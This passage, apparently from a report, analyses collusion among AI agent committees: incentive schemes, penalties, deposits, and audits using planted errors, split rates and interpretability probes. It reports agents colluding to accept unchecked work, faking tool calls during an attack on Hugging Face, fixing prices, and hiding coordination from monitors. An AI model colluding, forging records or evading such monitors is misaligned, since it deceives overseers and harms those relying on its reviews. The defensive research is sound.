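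OpenAI's own account, published the same day, did not include the exact instructions the agents had received (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did disclose that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%, and that it took about a week to discover that its own agents were behind the attack.

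## Can incentives be designed so that collusion does not pay?

Incentives can make many forms of collusion unprofitable, mainly when someone can check what the agents report or when the colluders have reason to distrust each other. Rules that rely on the reports alone often stop one dishonest member but not two who collude.

Economists call the study of such incentives mechanism design. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns members' reports into a decision and rewards or penalties. Its designer assumes that members will report whatever serves them best, and looks for rules under which reporting the truth is best for each member.

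### Manipulation by one member and by a group

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, any rule that picks a winner from voters' rankings without using chance either lets one voter decide everything or sometimes lets a voter get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking. Suppose four of nine agents want to patch the refund service, four want to revert to the old code, and the ninth prefers a rewrite but would rather revert than patch. Each agent votes for one option, and the patch wins ties. If the ninth agent votes honestly for the rewrite, the patch wins, so it does better by voting to revert, which then wins by five to four.

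The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, such as approving or rejecting a change. Under majority rule, an agent that wants a change rejected never gains by voting to approve it, which makes the rule strategy-proof. It is also group-strategy-proof, meaning that no group can gain by misreporting together, provided its members care only about this decision and can't reward each other. Agents that review each other's code every week can trade votes, so they don't meet that condition.

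A rule can also stop any agent from gaining by lying alone but still let two agents gain by lying together. Suppose the committee draws one ballot at random and adopts the option it names. One agent values the patch at 10, reverting at 8 and the rewrite at 0, and another values them at 0, 8 and 10. Neither gains by lying alone, since its ballot matters only if the committee draws it. But if both agree to name reverting, each gets 8 whenever the committee draws one of their ballots, instead of an average of 5. This deal is arguably a fair compromise, but other deals let two members impose a loss on everyone else.

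### How two liars beat the Clarke mechanism

The pivotal mechanism, which the economist Edward Clarke described in 1971, uses payments to keep members honest. Each member reports what a project is worth to it, and the project goes ahead if the total is positive. A member whose report changes the decision pays the others' combined net loss from the change. The money must leave the committee, or members would have a reason to make each other pay.

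Suppose three members value a project at +10, +10 and −30. It would do more harm than good, so it should fail. The table compares what happens when everyone is honest with what happens when the first two members each report +40.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | +10 | +10 | −30 | −10 | Fails |
| Total without this member | −20 | −20 | +20 | | |
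| Payment | 0 | 0 | 20 | | |
| Joint lie | +40 | +40 | −30 | +50 | Passes |
| Total without this member | +10 | +10 | +80 | | |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

Member 1 can't profit by lying alone. It would have to report more than 20 to get the project through, and would then pay 20 for something worth 10. When members 1 and 2 both lie, the project would pass even without member 1's report, because member 2's reported 40 outweighs member 3's −30. Member 1 therefore pays nothing, and neither does member 2, for the same reason. Each gains 10, while member 3 loses 30.

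The two liars don't need to exchange money, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. Their only risk is that one reports honestly anyway and leaves the other to pay 20, a risk that an owner with two seats doesn't face.

Clarke's mechanism shares this weakness with the wider family it belongs to, named after Theodore Groves. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* recounts Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's 1979 proof that no mechanism in this family can resist even a single coalition of two. Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock had defended these mechanisms in 1977, arguing that groups can also manipulate markets and majority votes.

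Green and Laffont suggested asking only a random sample of members. If the committee asks two of the three members above, it may draw one liar and member 3. The project then passes by 40 to 30, and the liar pays 30 for something worth 10. Over the three possible draws, the liars each gain nothing on average, but they would each have gained 3.3 by being honest. The drawback is that honest members will approve the harmful project whenever the draw leaves out member 3, which happens a third of the time.

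### Agreements that withstand colluders and faults

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines how much collusion an equilibrium can withstand. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single member can gain by departing alone. It is k-resilient if no group of up to k members can make any of its own members better off by departing together. This test is strict because an equilibrium fails it even if the deal benefits only one colluder, who might have threatened or hijacked the rest.

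A set of strategies is t-immune if up to t members can do anything without making the others worse off. This condition matters because some members don't respond to incentives as the designer expects. In the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared nothing, which was the selfish choice, but others shared a great deal without any reward. An equilibrium is (k,t)-robust if it withstands k colluders and t unpredictable members at once.

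One secret-sharing protocol uses uncertainty to remove the incentive to cheat. Several members each hold part of a secret number and need each other's parts to reconstruct it. A selfish member would prefer to receive the others' parts and withhold its own. The protocol therefore runs in rounds. In each round, the parts encode the real secret with probability α and a worthless zero otherwise, and nobody can tell which until they have exchanged parts. If a member withholds its part, the others stop. Suppose that learning the secret together is worth 10 to a member, learning it alone is worth 50, and never learning it is worth 0. Withholding is then worth at most 50α, so a member gains nothing by it if α is 0.2 or less. At 0.2, the members need five rounds on average to learn the secret.

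The protocol replaces a mediator, a trusted party that would collect everyone's reports in private and tell each member what to do. The group size needed to replace the mediator depends on what else the members can rely on. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) gives the limits when messages arrive on time. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that an earlier limit can't be improved when messages may arrive after any delay.

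| What the members can rely on | Required size n | Smallest group for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages with unpredictable delays | n > 4k + 4t | 13 |
| Private messages that arrive on time | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| The same, plus known payoffs and a way to punish everyone if someone cheats | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| Messages that reach all members identically | n > 2k + 2t | 7 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 6 |
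| Cryptography and a trusted list of everyone's keys | n > k + t | 4 |

In the last three rows, a member may still gain a very small amount by cheating. With k = 0, the second row becomes n > 3t, the limit for Byzantine agreement. A group below any of these limits can still carry out some agreements alone, but not all.

A committee of nine can withstand one colluder and one faulty member using only private messages that arrive on time, but not two colluders and one faulty member. These limits apply only to agreements that would already be robust with a mediator. The Clarke mechanism isn't, because two liars can succeed even when a trusted program counts the reports, and adding members doesn't fix this. Some tasks fail for a different reason. If members want to know whether the number of "yes" votes is odd, one of them can lie about its vote, work out the right answer privately and leave the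 others with the wrong one.

### Making side deals unprofitable

A designer can also assume that members will try to bribe each other, and set payments so that no bribe benefits both sides. Suppose a faulty change is worth $100 to its author if it passes, and the company pays reviewers a bounty for proving a fault. If the bounty is $30, the author can pay a reviewer $50 to stay silent, and both gain. If the bounty is more than $100, no such deal is possible.

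Laffont and David Martimort showed in papers from 1997 and 2000 that the designer can make collusion unprofitable by exploiting what the colluders hide from each other. In their model, a go-between draws up the side deal but must give every member a reason to join and to reveal what it knows. The designer writes the main contract so that no side deal the go-between can arrange improves on honest play.

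For example, a faulty change may be worth either $100 or $40 to its author, with equal probability, and only the author knows which. If the reviewer can collect a $30 bounty for reporting the fault, a $35 bribe for silence would leave both better off in either case. But a reviewer who can name only one price does best to ask for $100. The author pays half the time, and the reviewer collects the bounty otherwise, for an average of $65. Asking for $40, which the author would always pay, earns only $40. The reviewer therefore reports half of the faults, although both sides could have gained from silence.

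AI agents may have fewer secrets about what a deal is worth to them. Two agents that share a memory can look up each other's valuations, and two agents with the same owner have nothing to negotiate. Laffont and Martimort also found that collusion makes it less useful to check one member's report against another's, because colluders can prepare their answers together. Without collusion, such checks secure honest reports for little extra payment when members know related things.

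### Paying agents for reports nobody can check

Comparing reports is still attractive when nobody knows the right answer, because the company has nothing else to check them against. Peer prediction methods reward a report according to how it relates to other members' reports. The simplest version rewards two agents if they agree.

Suppose two agents review code changes and are rewarded whenever their verdicts agree. One change in ten is faulty, and each agent judges a change correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. If both report honestly, they agree on 68% of changes. If both always say "good" without looking, they agree every time and earn more. Rewarding simple agreement can also discourage honesty without collusion. When an agent finds a fault, there is only a 38% chance that the other has found one too, so the agent can expect to earn more by saying "good".

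Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser solved the second problem in 2005. Their method turns each agent's report into a forecast of what the other agent will report. In this example, a report of a fault raises the forecast chance that the other agent will report one from 26% to 38%. The method pays each agent for the accuracy of its forecast, using a formula that gives an honest agent the best average score if its partner is also honest. The company must know these probabilities in advance. The method also leaves the first problem unsolved, because a "good" report forecasts that the other agent will probably say "good", and two agents that always say "good" always match that forecast. On one standard scale with a maximum of 1, they average 0.91, while honest agents average 0.63.

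In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix that uses many cases. It pays agents based on how often their reports on the same change agree, minus how often their reports on different changes agree. Two agents that always say "good" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Honest agents agree 68% of the time on the same change and 61.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn the 6.5-point difference. Later designs extend the idea to questions with more than two answers.

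This repair fails when agents share errors, because it rewards any pattern two agents have in common, even one unrelated to faults. If both agents flag every change longer than 500 lines, and half of all changes are that long, they earn 50 points. Two copies of one model that make identical mistakes earn 38.5 points, about six times as much as two independent agents of the same accuracy, although the second copy adds no information. A company that paid its reviewers this way would reward owners for running identical models. Pairing agents from different makers would reduce the problem but not remove it, since Kohli's judges from different families shared many of their errors.

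Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown raised a similar objection in 2016 about human graders, who can agree on an irrelevant cue that takes little effort to check. They found that paying people only for accuracy on a few cases checked by a trusted person can work better than also comparing them with their peers. For the code reviewers, an engineer could test a random sample of changes or plant known faults. The agents must not be able to tell which cases count, just as they must not be able to tell which rounds are worthless in the secret-sharing protocol.

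### Why penalties must grow with competence

Checking the outcome may still not be enough if agents can guess it. In the mutual-verification game, agents learn to accept work without the log that the rules require. Most of the work is correct, so blind acceptance usually turns out well. An obvious remedy is to punish an agent more heavily when it accepts incorrect work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large this penalty must be.

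Suppose the partner's work is correct with probability p, and the agent hasn't received the log. Accepting earns 1 point if the work is correct and costs 1 + λ points if it is wrong, where λ (lambda) is the extra penalty for a harmful approval. Rejecting costs 1 point if the work is correct and earns 1 if it is wrong. The average payoffs are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Setting them equal gives 2p = (1 − p)(2 + λ), so the penalty at which an agent no longer gains by accepting blindly is

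λ = (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

λ is about 11 at p = 0.87, the base model's success rate in the game, and rises to 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99. More competent partners make fewer mistakes, so an agent that blindly accepts their work is penalized less often, and each penalty must be larger to have the same effect. A company would have to keep raising the penalty as its agents improved. Luo and colleagues add that very large but rare penalties make training unstable, because a few bad outcomes dominate the signal.

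The formula also helps determine whether the rule is worth enforcing. At p = 0.87, rejecting everything is better than accepting everything only if a wrong acceptance does at least 6.7 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If it does less harm than that, the company should want agents to accept blindly until it can get the logs to them.

### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by making the reward depend on whether the agent had the required evidence.

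| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better than accepting, whatever p is. But rejecting everything is not the best strategy, because a correct verdict with the log earns a point. A program compares the log's text with the messages to check whether the log arrived, so no language model has to judge that.

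They used this reward to train Qwen3.6-27B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The agents still saw the old feedback during the games, and only the training signal changed. The new signal scored each private note by the agent's next verdict, and each step of the agent's own task by whether the agent solved it. When the signal left out the task score, the agents became worse at their tasks.

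Training on 192 games of six episodes each reduced the agents' collusion rate in ten-episode games from 65% to 1%. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87% before training. The effect persisted with a reworded rule and with half or double the message limit. A trained agent also resisted collusion when paired with an untrained partner. It accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69% for the partner.

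The trained agents followed the rule much better than they found faults. Even when the channel was wide enough for complete logs, they accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work, as calculated from Luo and colleagues' published figures. The untrained agents accepted 18 of 26. Receiving a complete log does not ensure that an agent reads it carefully. Some of these acceptances were made without a complete log, although the study's strict text check counts a log as missing even if only its formatting has changed.

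Luo and colleagues tested only pairs of agents, using one model in one game, on ten sequences of tasks. Their method needs a rule that a program can check against evidence, such as "approve only after the tests pass". It wouldn't work for a rule that depends on reviewers' judgment of whether a design is sound. The agents must also be unable to tamper with the evidence, since an agent that can forge a log can satisfy the check. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Records signed by the tools would make this harder.

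### Deposits and rewards for reporting

A company that can't retrain its agents can still try to turn colluders against each other. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed such a scheme for robots and other agents that share physical tasks. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. If a member of a colluding group reports the others before they do any damage, it receives their deposits. For a group of n colluders and a deposit D, reporting pays if

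(n − 1) × D > the profit from colluding

With a deposit of 1,000, a member of a group of five can earn 4,000 by reporting. Larger groups are less stable because the reward is higher and more members can claim it. A reporter must also put down a second deposit, which it loses if the accused agents don't behave as it predicted.

Colluders can respond by demanding collateral from each other, which a member loses if it reports the collusion. *Proof of Diligence* (2024), which deals with programs that copy each other's checks instead of doing their own, concludes that the reward for reporting must then cover the lost collateral too. But the colluders can then demand more collateral. Liu and colleagues therefore hide the reporter's identity with a ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed a message without revealing who. They put the chance of guessing the reporter at one in ten,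 since their system has ten agents. But only the colluders know about the deal, so if there are two of them, the one who didn't report knows who did.

Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations where a task earned 100 points. With no deposit, all the agents colluded. With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped at 2,000. With randomness high, only deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 brought the collusion rates of all three models close to zero. At a deposit of 1,000, removing the reporter's anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. In a trial with physical robots, two arms competed for blocks and a car could get in their way. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit to block the other, and the car got the arms to bid against each other. With the scheme, the models announced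 that they wouldn't collude.

These results are encouraging, but they fit the theory less closely than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' formula for a safe deposit assumes the worst case, in which two colluders take every task. For 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, it gives a deposit of 50,000, many times the amount that was enough in the tests. The simulated colluders probably earned much less than the formula assumes, but the models may also have reacted to the announcement of a penalty without comparing the amounts.

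Large rewards also invite false accusations. An agent that accuses four others risks one deposit to gain four, so lying pays if the company believes it more than one time in five. The scheme also requires a deal that someone can report. The three reviewers in the refund example let a fault through without discussing it, so they have no agreement to reveal. For such cases, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate agents that earn rewards only for spotting suspicious patterns in the others' behaviour. Their reports could trigger an audit, and a moderate risk of detection might be enough to deter some agents.

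### When does a language model respond to a payoff?

All these schemes assume that agents notice their payoffs and act on them. Pricing experiments show that language models can do this, but the wording of their instructions may matter just as much. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that small changes to innocuous phrases in the instructions altered how far agents raised prices above the competitive level.

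Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used two of their prompts to compare three remedies. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One warned against actions that undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Two agents running on DeepSeek V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. The table gives their average prices over the last 50 rounds.

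| Remedy | Prompt about protecting profit | Prompt about undercutting | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

The penalty reduced an agent's profit when prices stayed high, and it grew the longer they did. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a regulator. A payoff can therefore change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't know the rule behind it. With the first prompt, the penalty lowered the price by 22 cents, but switching to the second prompt without a penalty lowered it by 33 cents. The third seller had the largest effect, partly because it took customers from the other two, which a regulator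 can't easily arrange. Garra ran each combination only seven times, with a single model, so the ranking of the remedies is tentative.

Cahyono's unexplained penalty, by contrast, had little effect. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Garra's penalty applied from the first round, grew and shrank with the price, and had 300 rounds to take effect. Cahyono's came after the habit had formed, and the agents had only four episodes to adjust. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

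The instructions also determine whether an agent tries to maximise its score. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, GPT-4.1 accepted unfair hints much less often without an instruction to maximise its points. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack helped their peers when they could expect nothing in return, so a scheme designed for selfish agents would have rested on a false assumption. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) adds that classical definitions of group manipulation don't cover pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

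In Abraham and colleagues' terms, an agent that ignores its payoff is one of the t unpredictable members, not one of the k colluders. Their limits are useful if only a few agents behave this way. But nine copies of one model with the same instructions will probably all respond to a payment or all ignore it, so t could easily be nine.

Financial incentives also affect the owner before they affect the agent. A deposit can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it, but it gives the owner a reason to choose a more careful model or rewrite the instructions. This works best if each owner has one committee seat, because an owner with five seats has no reason to let one of its agents report the other four.

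Before relying on any such scheme, a company can run its committee on the same cases with the payments as planned, with them reversed, and with no mention of them. If the verdicts stay the same, the payments aren't what keeps the agents honest.

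## How can a failed committee be recognised?

A committee's votes can give the first warning, because members that judge independently should disagree fairly often. In the earlier example of 20 independent members who are each right 90% of the time, at least two end up on each side in 61% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues derive the probability of such a split for n members with accuracy p:

P(split) = 1 − pⁿ⁻¹ × (n(1 − p) + p) − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × (np + 1 − p)

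The first subtracted term is the probability that at most one member is wrong, and the second is the probability that at most one is right. For nine members with an accuracy of 80%, the formula gives an expected split rate of 56%. If such a committee splits on only 30% of cases, its members may be copying each other or making the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a dissent deficit.

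In simulations, 14 independent members, each 70% accurate, split 95% of the time. With a latent correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between members, they split 63% of the time, about as often as six or seven independent members would. All 14 correlated members were wrong together in about one in 66 cases, compared with one in 20 million for independent members.

Easy questions can produce the same shortfall. If nine independent members are always right on half of the cases and 60% accurate on the rest, they average 80% but split on only 46% of cases. Differences in accuracy between members can also produce it. Eight members who are always right and one who is always wrong vote eight to one every time, so they never split in this sense, while nine equal members with the same average accuracy would split on 26% of cases. A fair comparison therefore needs each member's accuracy on cases of similar difficulty.

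A normal split rate doesn't prove independence. Sasahara and colleagues construct a four-member panel with positively correlated votes that splits 40% of the time, compared with 26% for independent members. The formula gives the same split rate for an accuracy of 20% as for 80%, so the split rate can't be used to tell a good committee from a bad one.

### Tests with known answers

#### Planted errors

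The most direct test is to give the committee cases with known faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) did this with six openly available models that judged other agents' work on simulated hospital records. Ghafouri took 193 correct pieces of work and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold dose or the wrong patient. Comparing each copy with its original prevents a judge from scoring well by objecting to everything. When the judges saw only the agents' final answers, they flagged 56% of the correct work and could not tell it from the faulty work.

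When the judges had the full record, a majority of them caught 87% of the faults, compared with 84% for the average judge. But when an agent had misreported a value from the hospital data, the average judge caught the error 49% of the time and the majority only 35%. When most judges miss a fault, the vote discards the objections of those that saw it. Some judges also noticed a wrong value and still passed the work. Adding a program that checked fixed rules raised the overall detection rate to 97%.

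Planted errors show what a committee misses but not why, and they have to resemble the errors that matter. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 mistakes in engineering solutions, each misstating a rule or formula without changing any digit, and its four judges marked at most about a third of them as errors. A company that plants only wrong digits would not discover this weakness.

Having a language model write the faulty cases is risky. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a length limit had cut off one model's false answers in Turkish, which was discovered only when someone read the texts. Ghafouri avoided this problem by using fixed rules to make the changes, and added 60 harmless edits to check that the judges weren't simply reacting to any change.

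#### Joint failures

An auditor can also shuffle each member's errors among cases of similar difficulty, as Kohli did. If members fail together much more often in the real data than in the shuffled data, their errors are dependent.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds a check for questions with several wrong options. The check tests whether two models that both fail choose the same wrong option more often than chance predicts, and it gives more weight to matches on unlikely options. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a large overlap in errors when it gave three language models 84 items that another judging model had confidently got wrong. The three models repeated the errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

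When committee members fail together more often than chance would predict, that is good evidence that their failures are dependent, but it doesn't show why. The members may share training data, rely on the same false manual or have agreed to vote together.

#### Replacing a member or questioning it alone

Replacing one member can reveal a habit the others have developed together. In Cahyono's experiments, newcomers often learned the habit too if the reward continued, so an auditor should look at their first verdicts. When the replacement was the same model, no pair colluded in the first episode after the change, because the newcomer always began by rejecting.

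Replacing a committee member can't expose an error that the new member shares. In *EngTrace*, leaving out one of three judges changed scores by at most 0.006, even though each judge accepted at least 90% of the wrong steps it saw from all but one of the tested models. The small change in scores therefore doesn't show that the panel was sound.

Questioning members separately tests whether they influence each other. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which language models gave wrong answers after seeing a false consensus, although they had answered correctly alone. If objections appear only when members are alone, the group has probably suppressed them. If no objections appear, the members may share a blind spot, have the same orders from an owner, or still remember an earlier agreement. The auditor should therefore also remove the members' notes and past messages.

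### Who gains, and at whose expense?

Collusion should also be visible in who benefits from the members' choices. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this in teams of agents meant to cooperate. In one task, each agent can claim one software ticket. The team earns points for finished and urgent tickets, and loses points when agents take work that doesn't suit them or claim the same ticket.

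A group of two or more agents colludes, by their definition, if its choices reduce the team's score by at least some amount Δ:

score when the team works as intended − score with the group's choices ≥ Δ

The first score is what the same team gets under the same rules without collusion, rather than the best possible score, because nobody can guarantee that a team will reach the best one. Two agents that privately agree not to claim the same ticket are not colluding if the team's score doesn't fall.

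An honest mistake can also lower the score, so Nakamura and colleagues also measure the coalition's advantage. They calculate how many more points each agent could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average missed points minus the coalition's average. If each coalition member missed one point and each of the other agents missed four, the advantage is three.

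This measure can reveal a coalition even if it does little damage overall. In a hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage over the others while the team's total loss stayed at its normal level.

#### The secret-channel test

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models, each on the same ten setups with and without the private channel. GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. In another version, the researchers also told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

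| Change compared with a public channel only | Private channel | Private channel and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

A rise in 11 of 19 models is close to what chance would produce, since about half would show some rise even if the private channel had no effect. Across all models, the channel raised the average advantage by 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The average collusion rating rose by 0.51, which is unlikely to be chance, but a rating of 2 can still mean normal cooperation. In one published message, an agent that had not been instructed to collude claims a ticket that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicates.

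These results are too weak to support the paper's claim that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel. The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of extra communication from the effect of secrecy. In a larger test of GPT-4.1-mini, with 50 setups in total, the advantage rose by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30), but Nakamura and colleagues had picked this model because its first result was large.

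#### Plans that don't become actions

Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't help them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Pairs running on Kimi K2 were instructed to collude but gained little, even when they chose their tickets before everyone else, and they passed over better tickets that were available. In other cases, a coalition gained an advantage while its messages looked harmless. Across the 19 models, changes in the collusion rating were not clearly related to changes in the advantage.

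An auditor who reads only transcripts may therefore blame agents for harm they didn't cause and miss a coalition that says nothing suspicious. Actions alone don't show whether the agents planned an outcome, reached it by luck or happened to share a preference. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face discussed their plans openly, but the three reviewers who passed the refund fault left no messages about it.

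Reading private messages can also disrupt a coalition. When a monitor running on the same model as the agents read the private channel and reported deals to the whole team, the average advantage of pairs instructed to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents formed the coalition, but a real auditor usually doesn't. A committee of nine contains 36 pairs, and one of them will have the largest advantage even if every agent is honest. The auditor should use one set of cases to find suspects and a separate set to measure their advantage.

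### What do collusion probes respond to?

Agents can hide a plan in ordinary-looking text, so researchers have also tried to detect collusion with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced a collusion-detection benchmark called NARCBench, and the paper's probes separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

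Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, examine what such probes had learned to recognise. They simulated 2,500 discussions among three to eight copies of Qwen3 14B. The agents talked for four rounds, then chose between a fair option and a worse one. In 1,000 discussions, some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the worse option, and groups of two or more colluders also had a private channel. Mohsin and Rahman report detector performance as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random colluding case above a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

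They found three pitfalls in the way researchers evaluate these detectors:

- **The result gives the answer away.** If researchers test a detector after the vote and count only successful collusion, a rule that flags any vote for the target scores 0.990. Before the vote, the same rule detects nothing. The remedy is to test detectors before the vote and include failed attempts.
- **The detector recognises the instructions.** Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same secret instructions but refused to follow them. The NARCBench method could not tell them from colluders, scoring 0.46. The best new probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instructions from the text the model processed.
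- **The public discussion may contain no evidence.** In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A classifier that knew every agent's public position caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 86% for the best probe. The probe's lead therefore doesn't mean that monitors of public text read badly.

Removing the instructions also gives the probe unfamiliar material, which may explain part of the fall to 0.61. But in discussions where colluders had the instructions and didn't act on them, the probe still raised an alarm 59% of the time.

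A fair test also needs agents that coordinate honestly in private, because otherwise a detector could pass just by recognising extra instructions or private talk. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents a private channel and asked them to compare notes, check that the group had overlooked no evidence, and then judge for themselves. Their reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that refused to collude and 76% of honest coordinators. A company using it would often investigate reviewers who had only divided up their work.

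Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe on agents that all received the same instructions and could choose whether to collude. The probe scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers after they removed the instructions, so the activity contains some information about the decision. When they added honest coordinators to its training, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one discussion in 100 involves collusion, fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

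In the mutual-verification game, where collusion arises without instructions, the best probe tested did no better than chance. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because the agents discuss the arrangement openly. Probes also need access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't get when they rent a closed model.

### An audit of nine reviewers

Suppose the payments company audits its nine reviewers on 200 past changes whose faults it now knows. Engineers class 100 of the changes as easy and 100 as hard. Every reviewer correctly judges all the easy changes and 60 of the hard ones, so each has an overall accuracy of 80%.

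The formula predicts 113 splits for nine independent members with that average. Applied separately to easy and hard changes, it predicts 93. The committee actually splits on 84. Difficulty therefore explains 20 of the 29 missing splits, but the remaining nine are about three times the typical random variation. This gap justifies more tests but not an accusation.

| Test and result | What the company could do | What it still wouldn't know |
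|---|---|---|
| Agents 2, 5 and 8 are wrong together on 40 hard changes, compared with 16 for other pairs | Count the three as one vote for now | Whether they share a model, a source, an owner or an agreement |
| The committee rejects 18 of 20 ordinary planted faults but only one of ten involving simultaneous requests, and approves nearly all corrected versions | Test every change with simultaneous requests | Why the reviewers miss these faults |
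| Questioned alone, without notes or authors' names, the three are wrong together on only 17 hard changes | Hide notes and names, and collect votes before discussion | Whether the three conformed, traded favours or followed orders |
| The three approve nine of ten faulty changes under a contractor's name and three of the same ten under an engineer's | Bar the three from judging the contractor's work and review their past approvals | Whether they agreed on this or someone told them to do it |
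| A new agent from another operator takes agent 5's seat and immediately rejects faulty changes that 2 and 8 approve | Keep the new agent and watch 2 and 8 | Whether the new agent will learn the same habit |
| Payment records show that the contractor runs all three original agents | Remove them and repeat the votes they decided | Whether the contractor has other seats under other names |

A bloc of three that always votes alike would reduce the expected number of split votes only from 93 to 84, so the company could easily have missed the bloc if it looked only at split votes. If the three had instead used a private channel to divide up the checks, and had favoured nobody, the company would have no reason to punish them, but it should still not count their votes as independent.

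The company should also keep some planted cases secret and repeat them regularly, because a provider can update a model or restrict access to it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that a new version of an essay-grading model could shift scores by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Repeating test items also revealed that a provider had moved one of the judges to restricted legacy access mid-study.

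## Which democratic safeguards work for AI agents?

Several democratic safeguards can make a committee of AI agents more reliable, but most depend on conditions that human voters meet and copied programs may not. A lottery, for example, protects a committee only if the members of the pool differ. Some safeguards are also meant to protect the voters, and whether that protection matters for agents depends on why people use majority rule.

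### Why let the majority decide?

Condorcet's argument for majority rule is about accuracy, so it isn't a reason to keep the rule when another one makes fewer or less serious mistakes, as in Li and Hai's tests.

Other arguments for majority rule apply even if no answer is correct. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one changed vote break a tie. Douglas Rae proposed and Michael Taylor proved in 1969 that people who don't know which proposals will come up have the best chance of getting their way under majority rule. Philosophers such as Jeremy Waldron argue that majority rule shows respect for people who disagree in good faith, because it gives each view equal weight. People who had an equal say also have a reason to accept a decision they voted against.

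Only the accuracy argument applies directly to nine agents that review code, since the company and its customers bear the consequences of the decision. Equality can still matter when agents represent people whose interests conflict. Suppose five firms send agents to divide the cost of a shared warehouse. The firms have equal claims, so each should get one vote, even if one sends a poor negotiator and another sends two agents. Consent also belongs to the firms, which can agree to the procedure in advance and withdraw their agents' authority.

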